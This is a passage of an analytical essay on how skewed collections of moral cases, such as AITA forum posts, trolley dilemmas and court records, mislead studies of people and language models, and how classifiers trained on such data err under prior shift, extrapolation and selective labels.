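| Atari and colleagues, survey | People's own conversations, from memory | 21.5% |
| Atari and colleagues, recordings | Short snippets of talk | 4.7% |
| Atari and colleagues, Facebook | Private posts | 2.2% |

Atari and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two figures and the last two mainly to memory and self-image. When asked about moral talk, people look for examples, and the availability heuristic, which Schauer blames for judges' mistakes, makes such talk seem more common than it is. People may also count things they only wanted to say, and they may like to appear morally serious. On this view, memory is distorted in the same way as written records, because both preserve the unusual better than the ordinary.

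Another part of the gap comes from what the studies counted. Hofmann's participants could report acts they had only seen or heard about, and acts they never discussed. The length of time or talk that counts as one unit matters too. Suppose an hour contained seven separate bits of talk, each with a 4.7 percent chance of touching on morality. The chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.953^7$, or about 29 percent. Real conversation isn't so evenly spread, and talk is not the same as action, so the close match with Hofmann's figure is a coincidence. But the calculation shows that both figures could be right. A person's estimate for whole conversations should likewise be higher than the rate in short snippets, since one moral remark is enough for a long conversation to count.

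Atari and colleagues accept that self-reports and recordings may capture different sides of moral life. The people who wore the recorders included breast cancer patients and their partners, recently separated adults and people in a meditation study, and they were not chosen to represent the country. Still, the recordings are a better guide than self-reports to how much everyday talk an outsider would recognise as moral, and by that measure at least 95% of the snippets are not about morality.

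None of these figures measures how often moral dilemmas occur. Holding a door for a stranger counts as a moral event in Hofmann's study if the participant thinks so, but it involves no doubt or conflict. Dilemmas like those on AITA must arise in fewer than 28.9 percent of hours, but neither study shows how many fewer.

A rough calculation suggests that the forum captures very few moral events. At Hofmann's rate, about three and a half hours of a person's twelve-hour day include a moral event, or nearly 1,300 such hours a year. AITA received about 154,000 posts a year in the period that Yudkin and colleagues studied. If only a million people had considered posting there, the forum would have recorded about one in 8,000 of these hours. It had more than three million members by the time Nguyen and colleagues wrote, so the true share is probably smaller.

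Some kinds of event are also much more likely to be recorded than others. More than half of the events in Hofmann's study were good acts, and people were more likely to report doing or receiving a good act than a bad one. The forum leaves out almost all good acts. All 29 of Yudkin's types describe something the poster may have done wrong, and the best verdict a poster can get is that they are not to blame. A system trained on AITA could see hundreds of thousands of judgments, none of them meant to call an act kind or generous.

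### Researchers who choose the contested posts

Many AITA posts don't divide readers much, so researchers who want disagreement filter the posts further. Reddit users do the same for fun on r/AITAFiltered, where a bot posts AITA threads in which no more than 70 percent of the votes went the same way.

Chen and colleagues took the dilemmas for their experiment from the 102,998 posts that Nguyen's team had collected up to the end of 2019. They kept the 9,998 posts with at least 50 verdicts in the comments, which favours posts that attracted attention. They then removed posts on rare topics and on topics that might upset participants, such as death, race and sex. From the rest they randomly drew 105 contested posts, where the minority made up 30 to 50 percent of the verdicts, and only 30 posts with a smaller minority. Contested posts therefore make up 78 percent of the 135 dilemmas in the resulting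 dataset, MoralMoments.

The researchers had good reason to choose closely divided posts. They wanted to know whether people respond to how confident each side sounds as well as to how large it is. When nearly everyone agrees, the majority usually sounds more confident too, so the two influences are hard to separate. When opinion is closely divided, either side may sound more confident.

A study of debates between language models was even more selective. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) collected 3,272 AITA posts from the first three months of 2025 and used the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most, to test the models' values harder. Pairs of models agreed immediately on 53 to 66 percent of these, depending on the pair. They would probably agree more often on the other 2,272 posts, and more often again on situations that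 nobody would think of posting.

Neither study claims to show how people or models handle ordinary situations. Later users may mistake the posts for a sample of everyday life, because they come from real people and concern gifts, weddings and rent. Suppose a system misjudges 40 percent of contested posts and 10 percent of the others. It would be wrong about 33 percent of the time on a set with MoralMoments' proportions, but 16 percent of the time on the original pool if only 20 percent of the posts there were contested.

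Chen and colleagues chose posts at random within each group, so anyone who knows the proportion of contested posts in the pool can make this correction. But the corrected error rate applies only to the pool, which consists of heavily discussed AITA posts on common topics. The pool excludes the 93,000 posts with fewer than 50 verdicts, as well as minor disagreements, such as those over a thermostat, that people settle without posting about them.

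## Do trolley dilemmas mislead about ordinary moral decisions?

Philosophers can invent their cases instead of waiting for someone to sue or post online. The most famous is the trolley problem. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram, who can stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto another where there is only one. She expected readers to agree at once that the driver may steer towards the one. But a surgeon may not kill an unwilling donor to save five patients who need organs, although the numbers are the same.

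The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote the best-known versions of the trolley problem. In the *switch* case, a bystander can divert the trolley from five workers to one. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a fat man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Psychologists call any problem in which harming one person saves several a sacrificial dilemma. Though dramatic, neither case is very contested on its own, since most people approve of the switch and disapprove of the push. The puzzle is why the two verdicts differ.

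The format of trolley dilemmas excludes most of what people rely on in ordinary decisions. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn gives the example of deciding whether to report a colleague's misconduct. The table compares that decision with a trolley dilemma.

| | Trolley dilemma | Reporting a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Certain | The colleague may lose the job, or nothing may happen |
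| Options | Two | Report, wait, ask for advice, talk to the colleague first |
| People affected | Strangers | Someone you will see on Monday |
| Stakes | Death | A job, a reputation, a working relationship |
| Afterwards | Nobody can undo it | You can apologise, explain or help |

Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, adds that the decision-maker is always an individual, never an institution, and that the possible victims are nearby and identifiable. The choice also comes up only once, so readers don't have to think about what would happen if thousands of people followed the same principle.

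### Why philosophers built it that way

Each restriction in a trolley dilemma removes a way to avoid the moral question. If the driver could sound a horn, readers would tell him to sound it. If the outcomes were uncertain, two readers who disagreed might be disagreeing about the odds. If two cases differ in only one feature, that feature must explain any difference between the verdicts. Kamm (2024), in lectures on the trolley problem, compares constructing such cases to scientific experiments.

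Foot was testing the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm you foresee but don't intend, even when intending the same harm would be wrong. The doctrine seems to explain her cases, because the tram driver doesn't need the lone worker to die, while the surgeon needs the donor's organs. Foot preferred another explanation, that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver must injure either five people or one, so he should injure one. The surgeon can avoid injuring anybody by letting the five die.

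Thomson's switch case challenges Foot's explanation by putting a bystander, rather than the driver, in control of the trolley. A bystander who does nothing only fails to help the five, so Foot's principle seems to forbid turning the trolley, yet most people would allow it. In 2008 Thomson decided that the bystander may not turn it, while Kamm defends Thomson's earlier view. Philosophers have only their own judgment to check such verdicts, whereas a physicist can repeat an experiment and check the measurement against an instrument.

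There is also a psychological reason for using extreme cases. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, which offers researchers a set of dilemmas taken from historical events, argues that the losses have to be permanent, because otherwise participants remove the conflict by supposing that somebody will compensate the victim later. But people often settle ordinary conflicts partly by making amends, so dilemmas that rule this out can't show how they do it.

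### Certain deaths and small risks

Barbara Fried, a law professor, thinks trolley dilemmas mislead most by making outcomes certain. Most harm outside crime comes from useful activities that carry a small risk to people nobody can name in advance. Stanford Law School's *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions* explains her argument with the example of driving. Any driver may hit a pedestrian, even at the legal limit of 55 miles an hour. Lowering the limit to 45, 35 or 10 would reduce the risk. If no amount of care removes it entirely, a principle against endangering some people for the benefit of others seems to forbid driving altogether. Legal philosophers usually answer that people must only drive without negligence. Fried replies that their definition of negligence always involves weighing the danger to others against the burden of avoiding it, which is the kind of adding up they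 had meant to avoid.

Fried applies the same test to contractualism, the view that conduct is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Many contractualists look for principles that protect individuals without summing gains and losses across people. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), she concludes that many of these principles still amount to summing. She finds that the rest work only for "a handful of oddball cases" and would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risks.

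A verdict about certain death may not carry over to risk. Suppose a city's ambulances could drive faster, which would save five patients a year and kill one pedestrian. Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge could accept the faster ambulances without contradiction. Nobody has singled out the pedestrian, and a typical resident is more likely to be one of the five than to be the one. This gives residents a reason to agree that the man on the footbridge doesn't have. The ambulance decision depends on how large the risk is and who bears it, and neither question arises in the trolley dilemma.

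Fried's argument is strongest against philosophers who offer principles they tested on trolley problems as general rules about harm. She also believes that trolley problems have diverted attention from the hard choices that every public policy involves. That is plausible but harder to check, because nobody knows what those philosophers would otherwise have written about.

Pincoffs (1971) made an older objection, which covers more than trolleys. In *Quandary ethics*, he rejected the idea that ethics is mainly about resolving situations in which people don't know what to do. *On Pincoffs's Conception of Ethics (1994)* says that he wanted ethics to return to the virtues and thought modern theories reduced morality to universal rules for action. On his view, good character often prevents a quandary from arising. The Zulu men who told Holleman that no man would sell his wife's goat without asking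 were describing husbands of this kind, who never appear in a list of dilemmas. But good people still face conflicts, as when a kind and honest doctor has one free bed for two patients and needs some way to choose between them.

### Do people's answers predict what they do?

Psychologists took up trolley problems for a different purpose, to find out how people actually think. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) counted at least 136 behavioural science papers that discussed trolley problems between 2000 and 2012, 65 of which reported new studies using them. Bauman and colleagues doubt that the results apply much beyond the laboratory.

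One worry about trolley dilemmas is that participants don't take them seriously. In one survey of undergraduates, 63 percent laughed at least a little at the footbridge case and 33 percent at the switch case. Foot's original article was partly a joke too. She remarked that the lone worker might survive, provided the driver didn't jump off and brain him with a crowbar.

Participants rated trolley problems as much less realistic than short scenarios about abortion or gay marriage. Excluding people who say they don't believe the scenarios doesn't fully solve this problem. Joshua Greene, who popularized trolley problems in psychology, and his colleagues excluded participants who said they couldn't take the scenarios seriously, 5 percent in one study and 12 percent in another. The remaining participants' doubts about whether pushing someone or flipping the switch would really work still affected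 their choices.

Bauman and colleagues worry most that trolley problems may not engage the same mental processes as other moral situations. People usually feel uncomfortable around those who disagree with their strong moral convictions. In a further survey, most participants found the trolley cases relatively unrealistic, and among them stronger convictions did not significantly predict this discomfort. Among the minority who found the cases more realistic, they did. This is a correlation, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but it fits what teachers see in class, where students don't shun a classmate who says they would push the man.

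Ordinary dilemmas also tend to involve a different conflict, between personal benefit and the good of others. In *Cardiac vagal modulation predicts decision-making in sacrificial and everyday moral dilemmas*, Prell, Maggioni and Starcke (2025) gave 112 people both sacrificial dilemmas and everyday ones of this kind. A measure of heart rhythm that researchers link to self-control rose by similar amounts during both, for instance by 29 and 33 percent among women. The two kinds of dilemma may therefore demand similar mental effort. But the bystander at the switch has nothing to gain, so a person's answer to the trolley dilemma doesn't show whether they would give up an evening to help a friend.

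The most direct test compares what people say they would do with what they do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), students first judged ten hypothetical sacrificial dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came one at a time to a laboratory with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal electric shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

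| | Real choice | Imagined choice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 192 | 83 |
| Would not shock the single mouse | 16% | 34% |
| Relation to answers on the ten dilemmas (odds ratio; 1 means none) | 1.35, not significant | 2.14, significant |

People who only imagined the choice were about twice as likely not to intervene to help the five mice. A student's answers to the ten dilemmas helped to predict the imagined choice but did not significantly predict the real one. However, students who had favoured sacrificing one to save several made the real choice faster and with less doubt and discomfort.

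These results call for caution. The study used mice rather than people, and on average the students put the chance that no shock would follow at 55 percent, though only 12 were certain of it and the results were much the same without them. Plunkett and Greene (2019) point out that the students had rated both options in each dilemma, sacrificing one and refusing to. The difference between the two ratings was a borderline predictor of the real choice, and the data favoured neither the presence nor the absence of a link. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) acknowledge that the gap between the two odds ratios was not statistically significant either. The difference between 16 and 34 percent is therefore the firmer finding, that people who faced the real choice were readier to redirect harm than those who only imagined it.

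Bostyn and his colleagues later ran a version of the mouse experiment with people. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes two studies with 794 participants, who could either let two people receive a painful but safe shock or have a third person receive it instead. This time the shocks were real. According to the abstract, answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted the choice, but Bostyn calls the connection "very modest" in his own account of the work.

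Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly, and Bostyn reports that the first decision did not predict the second. That switching rate is consistent with his report. If about 79 percent of people chose a given option in each round and their two choices were unrelated, 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or 33 percent, would switch. No questionnaire could predict a single act well if that act predicts so poorly what the same person does minutes later. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review that calls the evidence on prediction "rather mixed", notes that many studies measured both the judgment and the behaviour only once.

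Participants also gave reasons other than the number of victims or a refusal to cause harm. One thought the pair were better off because they had each other. Another wanted fate to decide. The second round differed from the first only in that some people had already suffered, a kind of history that standard trolley problems lack.

### Automated driving

Trolley problems seem most practical when a machine has to decide in advance whom to hit. In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars that can't avoid killing somebody. According to *Why the moral machine is a monster (2019)*, each visitor sees about 13 scenarios and picks one of two outcomes in each. The scenarios vary the number of deaths and also set, for example, passengers against pedestrians or the young against the old. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues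 reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, equivalent to roughly three million complete sessions. The visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of the public.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that the ethical questions in driving arise mostly in mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with poor visibility or turning across oncoming traffic. These situations come up constantly, and because many self-driving cars run the same software, each small choice affects many people.

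Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van at a crossing, 15 metres ahead of a car. The car starts to brake half a second later and slows by 7 metres per second every second. If it was travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, it stops after about 9 metres, but if it was travelling at 50, it is still moving at about 32 when it hits the child. Driving the last 100 metres at 30 instead of 50 takes about five seconds longer. If a child steps out on one approach in a million, the slower speed adds about 1,300 hours of travel time for each collision it prevents.

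This is a moral choice about risk, and the developer makes it every time the car nears a crossing, whether or not a child is there. It also comes before any trolley problem, because a car that had slowed down would have stopped, and nobody would have had to choose a victim. *The social impact of trolley problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that vehicles should slow or stop when they meet something uncertain and that building a "morality engine" into them solves the wrong problem. But a car that slowed for every uncertainty would hardly move, so Fried's question about the right speed limit still needs an answer.

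*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* defends the dilemmas by showing that similar situations can arise. In one example, a bus swerves into the path of an automated car on a two-lane bridge, and braking won't prevent a collision. The article acknowledges that other issues deserve at least as much attention, but argues that this doesn't make such cases unimportant. I agree, because developers need some policy for unavoidable crashes, and the example shows that such crashes can happen. But it doesn't show how often they happen, which a developer would need to know to decide how much effort the question deserves compared with the crossing.

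### What a controlled dilemma can establish

Defenders of trolley problems say that critics have mistaken their purpose. Plunkett compares them to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion reveals something about how everyone sees, even though it can't predict who needs glasses. Similarly, the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases may reveal two processes at work in most people. Greene and his colleagues' theory is that people weigh costs and benefits in both cases, but that pushing a man also provokes an emotional reaction that competes with the calculation. As the theory predicts, patients with damage to a frontal-lobe area important for emotion are more willing to approve of the push. Colman, Gold and Pulford add, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, that moral judgments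 are worth studying even when behaviour differs from them.

A controlled dilemma can show that a feature such as physical force can change people's verdicts when everything else stays the same. Philosophers can also use such a dilemma to test a principle meant to hold without exception, because a single clear exception refutes it, however bizarre. In the transplant case, a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Surgeons never face that choice, but anyone who says that people should always do whatever saves the most lives still has to answer it. The case is no objection to a rule of thumb meant only for everyday use.

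But the comparison with a laboratory fails when someone applies the result to ordinary life. A physicist who measures the pull of gravity in a vacuum can later add the effect of air, because physicists know how forces combine. There is no agreed law for combining moral considerations, and a feature that matters a lot between strangers may matter less between friends, or when one of the people involved suffered last time. A dilemma also can't show how often a feature occurs in life.

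Bauman and colleagues compare sacrificial dilemmas to fruit flies, which are good stand-ins for humans in genetics because their DNA works in basically the same way, but bad ones for studying bones because they have none. They don't want psychologists to abandon the dilemmas, but suggest putting the same conflicts into situations where they really arise, such as an engineer weighing the safety of a product or a manager deciding whom to lay off.

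### Trolley problems in tests of language models

Researchers now give similar dilemmas to language models. The table counts the trolley problems in four recent tests. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) asked five models for verdicts with and without extra reasoning. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could follow a stated order of moral priorities. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models ten versions of every scenario, each based on a different moral outlook, and collected 3,780 decisions. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models judge a dilemma differently when they see it as a picture.

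| Test | Items | Trolley problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madur | 100 scenarios | 15 | 15% |
| Singh and colleagues | 90 dilemmas | 15 | 17% |
| Ding and colleagues | 27 scenarios | 27 | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues | 84,240 samples | 10,240 | 12% |

Counting only the items that researchers label as trolley problems can understate the share of sacrificial dilemmas. Singh and colleagues have six groups of 15 items. Their example for the medical group is the transplant surgeon, and their example for the resource group is an overcrowded lifeboat from which someone must be thrown. If all the items in those two groups were similar, they and the trolley group would make up half the test. Yang and colleagues built their samples from 23 dilemmas, and in at least nine of these they could vary how many lives an action saves and how many are lost as a result. The label can also overstate the share.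 Ding and colleagues took their scenarios from an online game, *Absurd Trolley Problems*, and in one of them the trolley is heading towards nothing.

These four tests are not a random sample, so they can't tell us how common trolley problems are across the field. Other researchers use AITA posts, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen did for their debates between models. But the four do show that trolley problems are still a standard part of moral tests for AI, and one of the four uses nothing else.

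Some of the results are hard to interpret for the reasons Bauman and colleagues gave in the case of people. In one of the game's scenarios, the player can save five people only by sacrificing themselves. Sixty-two percent of human players refused, but every model chose the sacrifice. A language model has no life to lose, so its choice isn't evidence of unusual courage.

The same models can also look much more divided if a test includes more contested scenarios. In Madur's test, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios when they answered without extra reasoning. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 overall but only 0.08 on the other 21 scenarios.

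Selecting scenarios by disagreement can also produce an apparent improvement. With extra reasoning, the average number of model pairs that agreed on the 21 disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But Madur had picked these scenarios because the models disagreed on them without extra reasoning. Agreement on the other 79 was already complete, so changed answers could only lower it, while there was plenty of room to raise it on the 21. Overall agreement hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.79, so the rise on the 21 may partly reflect how Madur divided the scenarios.

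Two of the tests also keep the trolley dilemma's rule that nobody may ask questions or delay. Ding and colleagues instructed the models to answer "without evasion". Singh and colleagues counted a refusal as a choice to let events take their course. Both rules make sense when a trolley is seconds away. But if someone asks a chatbot whether to report a coworker, a good reply might begin by asking what the coworker did, and neither test could give a model credit for that.

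## How does a skewed set of cases produce errors in a trained model?

Testing a model on trolley problems can give a misleading picture of it, but training it on unusual cases changes the model. The simplest kind of model to study is a *classifier*, which takes a description and returns a probability for each verdict on a fixed list. Given plenty of correct examples, a good classifier learns how often each verdict goes with a description among recorded cases, but its users want to know how often the verdict applies among all situations that fit the description.

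A short formula connects the two. Take all the situations that fit a description $x$. Let $r_1(x)$ be the recording probability of those that deserve condemnation, and $r_0(x)$ the recording probability of the rest. Then

$$\text{odds in the record} = \text{odds among all situations} \times \frac{r_1(x)}{r_0(x)} .$$

Suppose 10 of 100 situations deserve condemnation. The odds of that verdict, meaning the probability that it applies divided by the probability that it doesn't, are 10 to 90. If an archive keeps half of the 10 and a tenth of the 90, it will hold 5 situations that deserve condemnation and 9 that don't, so the odds in the archive are five times as high.

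Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, sorts training sets by what determined which cases were recorded. If only the verdict affects recording, the ratio is the same for every description. If only the description affects it, the ratio is 1. If both do, the ratio can vary between descriptions.

### Prior shift

To study a disease cheaply, medical researchers often select people by diagnosis, recruiting as many patients as healthy people. A classifier trained on this sample in effect starts from a 50% chance that any given person is ill. The statistics blog Not Stats Chat (2025) notes that diagnostic tests developed on such samples often fail in real populations, where few people have the disease.

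Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction. For two verdicts, it multiplies the classifier's odds by the ratio of the base odds in use to the base odds in training. Suppose a classifier learns from forum verdicts of which 31 percent condemn the poster, the average that Yudkin and colleagues found on AITA. It gives a new situation a 60 percent chance of deserving condemnation. If only 3 percent of the situations that users describe deserve it, the corrected odds are

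$$\frac{0.60}{0.40} \times \frac{0.03/0.97}{0.31/0.69} = 1.5 \times 0.069 = 0.103 ,$$

which is a probability of 0.103 / 1.103, or about 9 percent. The description does count against the person, because it raises the odds from 0.45 to 1.5, a factor of 3.3. But odds that start at 0.03 are still small after the same increase.

| Classifier's answer | Corrected answer |
|---|---|
| 31% | 3% |
| 60% | 9% |
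| 80% | 22% |
| 94% | 52% |
| 99% | 87% |

The classifier therefore has to be about 94 percent sure before condemnation is more likely than not. Not Stats Chat points out that a user can get the same verdicts by moving the threshold for condemning someone, without changing the classifier.

The base rate among the cases a classifier meets in use is often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's answers to new cases without verdicts. They start with the training share, correct every answer for the current estimate, take the average corrected answer as the new estimate, and repeat until it stops changing. They tested this on a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two artificial classes. When one class made up 10 percent of the new cases, the procedure estimated its share at 14.7 percent on average. Correcting the answers with this estimate raised accuracy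 from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, close to the 94.0 percent reached with the true share.

Correcting for the mix of training cases can also raise a probability. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, collected 15,221 cases in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation and 1,573 in which it found none, but used only 1,573 of the violation cases to balance the two groups. If a classifier trained on the balanced set gave a case a 40 percent chance of being a violation, the corrected figure for the full collection would be about 87 percent.

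All this assumes that recorded cases with a given verdict resemble unrecorded cases with the same verdict. Saerens and colleagues express this as a requirement that the choice of examples depend only on the verdict. Namazov and colleagues came close to meeting it, because they removed cases from one group while keeping its mix of legal articles and dates. A forum does not meet it, because people post about quarrels, and both the guilty and the innocent in a quarrel differ from those in quiet situations.

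Applying the correction where the assumption fails can make the answers worse. In the invented archive of quiet and disputed situations, wrongdoing occurs in 46 percent of recorded cases but only 3.45 percent of all situations. Half of disputed situations involve wrongdoing, whether or not anyone records them, so a classifier that recognises a dispute is right to estimate a 50 percent chance of wrongdoing. The correction would lower that estimate to 4 percent.

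The correction also requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate for the training data. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, a 2026 paper on estimating such shifts, notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need adjustment before the correction. If readers on the forum condemn only 45 percent of the posts that the classifier gives a 60 percent probability, the corrected figure in the example should be 5 percent, not 9.

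### Extrapolation

A classifier can also go wrong when every verdict in its training data is right and cases with the same description receive each verdict in the right proportion. Suppose people ask a forum whether they were wrong to charge friends for a dinner, and all the charges are between $20 and $60 a head. Readers condemn about one in eight hosts who charged $20, half of those who charged $40 and seven in eight of those who charged $60. A simple classifier that sees only the charge learns that condemnation becomes more likely as the charge rises, and correctly predicts condemnation for charges above $40.

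Now a user describes asking each friend for $400. Most requests of that size are for a share of a holiday flat that everybody agreed to rent, so nobody posts about them. The classifier extends its rising curve to $400 and predicts with near certainty that the user is in the wrong. Its threshold is correct for dinners, but its training data had no large, acceptable requests that would have made the curve fall again.

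This kind of skew is called covariate shift, and it does little harm if the record includes some cases of every kind and the classifier is flexible enough to represent the true pattern. With enough $400 requests in the training data, a classifier whose curve could rise and then fall would learn to approve of them, even if dinners still made up most of the posts. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems, ordinary training is then enough without adjusting for the skew.

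A classifier that can only draw a rising curve will fit the dinners well and the holidays badly, because most of its training examples are dinners. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, a 2021 guide for medical researchers, calls such a model "over-constrained" and recommends giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the cases the model will be used on. Reweighting can't help, however, if the training data contain no holidays.

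A larger archive of skewed cases can help one training method and hurt another. Zadrozny tested several methods on a standard dataset about adults, choosing training examples so that people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as older people. As the skewed sample grew, it did less harm to logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a verdict directly from the features. The error rate of naive Bayes, which treats each feature as separate evidence, rose instead.

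Routine situations are especially likely to be missing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this problem in data that depend on experts' decisions. If some people are so easy to classify that experts always treat them the same way, the outcome of the other treatment never appears in the data. A model then has to extrapolate for exactly the people about whom the experts had no doubt. A forum similarly lacks examples of conduct that is obviously fine.

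A large neural network's flexibility doesn't determine its output where it has no training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards the single answer that would have done best on the training set if given for every input. For a classifier, that answer is a set of probabilities matching how often each verdict appears in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the networks, so the output depended more on constants learned in training. The trend held across eight datasets, one of them text, but not for inputs designed to fool the network.

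A network trained on the forum might therefore assign a very unfamiliar situation a probability of condemnation near 31 percent. Correcting for prior shift would reduce this to 3 percent, which is right on average. But the network would assign nearly the same probability to an act of kindness and a serious assault, since people post about neither.

### Hidden selection

When an American judge does not release a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this example to explain why it is hard to compare a model's predictions with a judge's.

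Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. The judge notices that 100 of them have brought their families to the hearing, and releases only those. Ten fail to return. If she had released the others as well, 40 of them would have failed to return. The true failure rate for defendants with this file is therefore 25 percent (50 of 200), but a classifier trained on the files and outcomes of the released defendants will predict 10 percent.

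Reweighting the cases can't correct this error. The 100 released defendants have the same file, so any weight based on the file applies equally to the ten who failed to return and the 90 who came back. Collecting more cases from the same judge would give the same 10 percent with a narrower margin of error. In the formula, the recorded odds are the true odds multiplied by an unknown ratio, here one third, so the true odds can't be calculated from the record alone.

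Zadrozny's solution is to obtain the facts that controlled the selection, for both recorded and unrecorded cases. In the example, someone would have to note which defendants had brought their families, including those the judge jailed. Without such facts or some further assumption, the data only narrow the true rate to between 5 and 55 percent, depending on what the 100 jailed defendants would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only partial answers about how well an algorithm could do when the judge sees more than the recorded information.

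The cricket club's lack of insurance and the farmer's reputation for causing trouble may have been hidden facts of the same kind. Forum verdicts are less prone to this problem because readers vote on the same text that a model can learn from, but a developer who keeps only the titles loses this advantage. Suppose most people who miss a brother's wedding are ill or abroad and never post, while those who post had usually quarrelled with him. Readers judge the quarrel described in the full story. A classifier that sees only "not going to my brother's wedding" will learn the verdict on people who quarrelled and apply it to people who stayed home with flu.

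### Labels that presuppose a dispute

A classifier can only choose from a fixed list of verdicts. In *Scruples* (2020), a dataset of 32,766 stories from the Reddit forum AITA for training and testing models, that list follows the forum's voting options.

| Label | Share |
|---|---|
| The author is wrong | 29.8% |
| The other person is wrong | 54.4% |
| Everyone is wrong | 4.8% |
| Nobody is wrong | 8.9% |
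| More information needed | 2.1% |

Suppose a user writes "I had soup for lunch and went back to work". The classifier has to divide 100 percent among these five labels. If it defaulted to the label proportions in its training data, as the networks in Kang and colleagues' experiments tended to do, it would give an 89 percent chance that somebody had done something wrong. "Nobody is wrong" is the closest answer, but the classifier learned that label from conflicts in which both sides had a point, and this message describes no conflict. The correction for prior shift can't add a label for such messages, because it only moves probability among the existing labels.

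The description of a case can also presuppose that it raises a moral issue. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that writers of moral test stories "pre-highlight" what matters by leaving out background details, using loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and ending with a forced choice. A model trained on such stories gets no practice at deciding whether a moral question has come up. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the ability to pick out morally relevant facts in a cluttered account from the ability to reason well about a simple case.

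Delphi had a wider range of answers. Its training data included praise, such as "yes, it is kind", as well as blame (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). But *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi gives a moral judgment on any input, so users still can't learn from it that a question isn't a moral one.

Researchers who predict the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights encountered a version of this problem. According to the Court's *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), it disposed of 38,573 applications in 2025, but only 7,011 by judgment. It declared the other 31,562 inadmissible or struck them out. When an application is inadmissible, for example because the applicant hasn't tried the national courts, the judges don't examine whether the state violated anyone's rights, so "violation" and "no violation" are both the wrong label.

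An early dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases had only two labels, "violation" and "no violation", and put inadmissible cases under "no violation". Namazov and colleagues found that, of the 3,549 cases with that label in the training portion, 2,612 were inadmissible and 652 were real findings of no violation. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) adds that nearly all the inadmissible cases began with the same kind of sentence, giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. A classifier could score well by recognising that sentence, without learning anything about human rights.

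Namazov and colleagues left inadmissible cases out of their dataset. This makes the labels accurate, but a classifier trained on the remaining cases has no suitable label for most of the applications that reach the Court, because most are inadmissible. It would also learn that violations are the usual outcome. According to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report*, the Court found at least one violation in 816 of the 914 judgments it delivered in 2025.

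### Classifiers and general language models

A general language model is trained on forum quarrels and court judgments within a much larger mixture of text, much of which has nothing to do with blame. Dividing out AITA's 31 percent can't correct its answers, because the model didn't learn its verdicts from AITA alone. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) draws this contrast between a classifier, whose developers can count the verdicts in its training data, and a model that nobody has trained for the task. For the second kind, the paper uses an "implicit prior", the average of the model's answers over a sample of cases. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) similarly estimates how strongly a language model favours each label and then divides out that bias.

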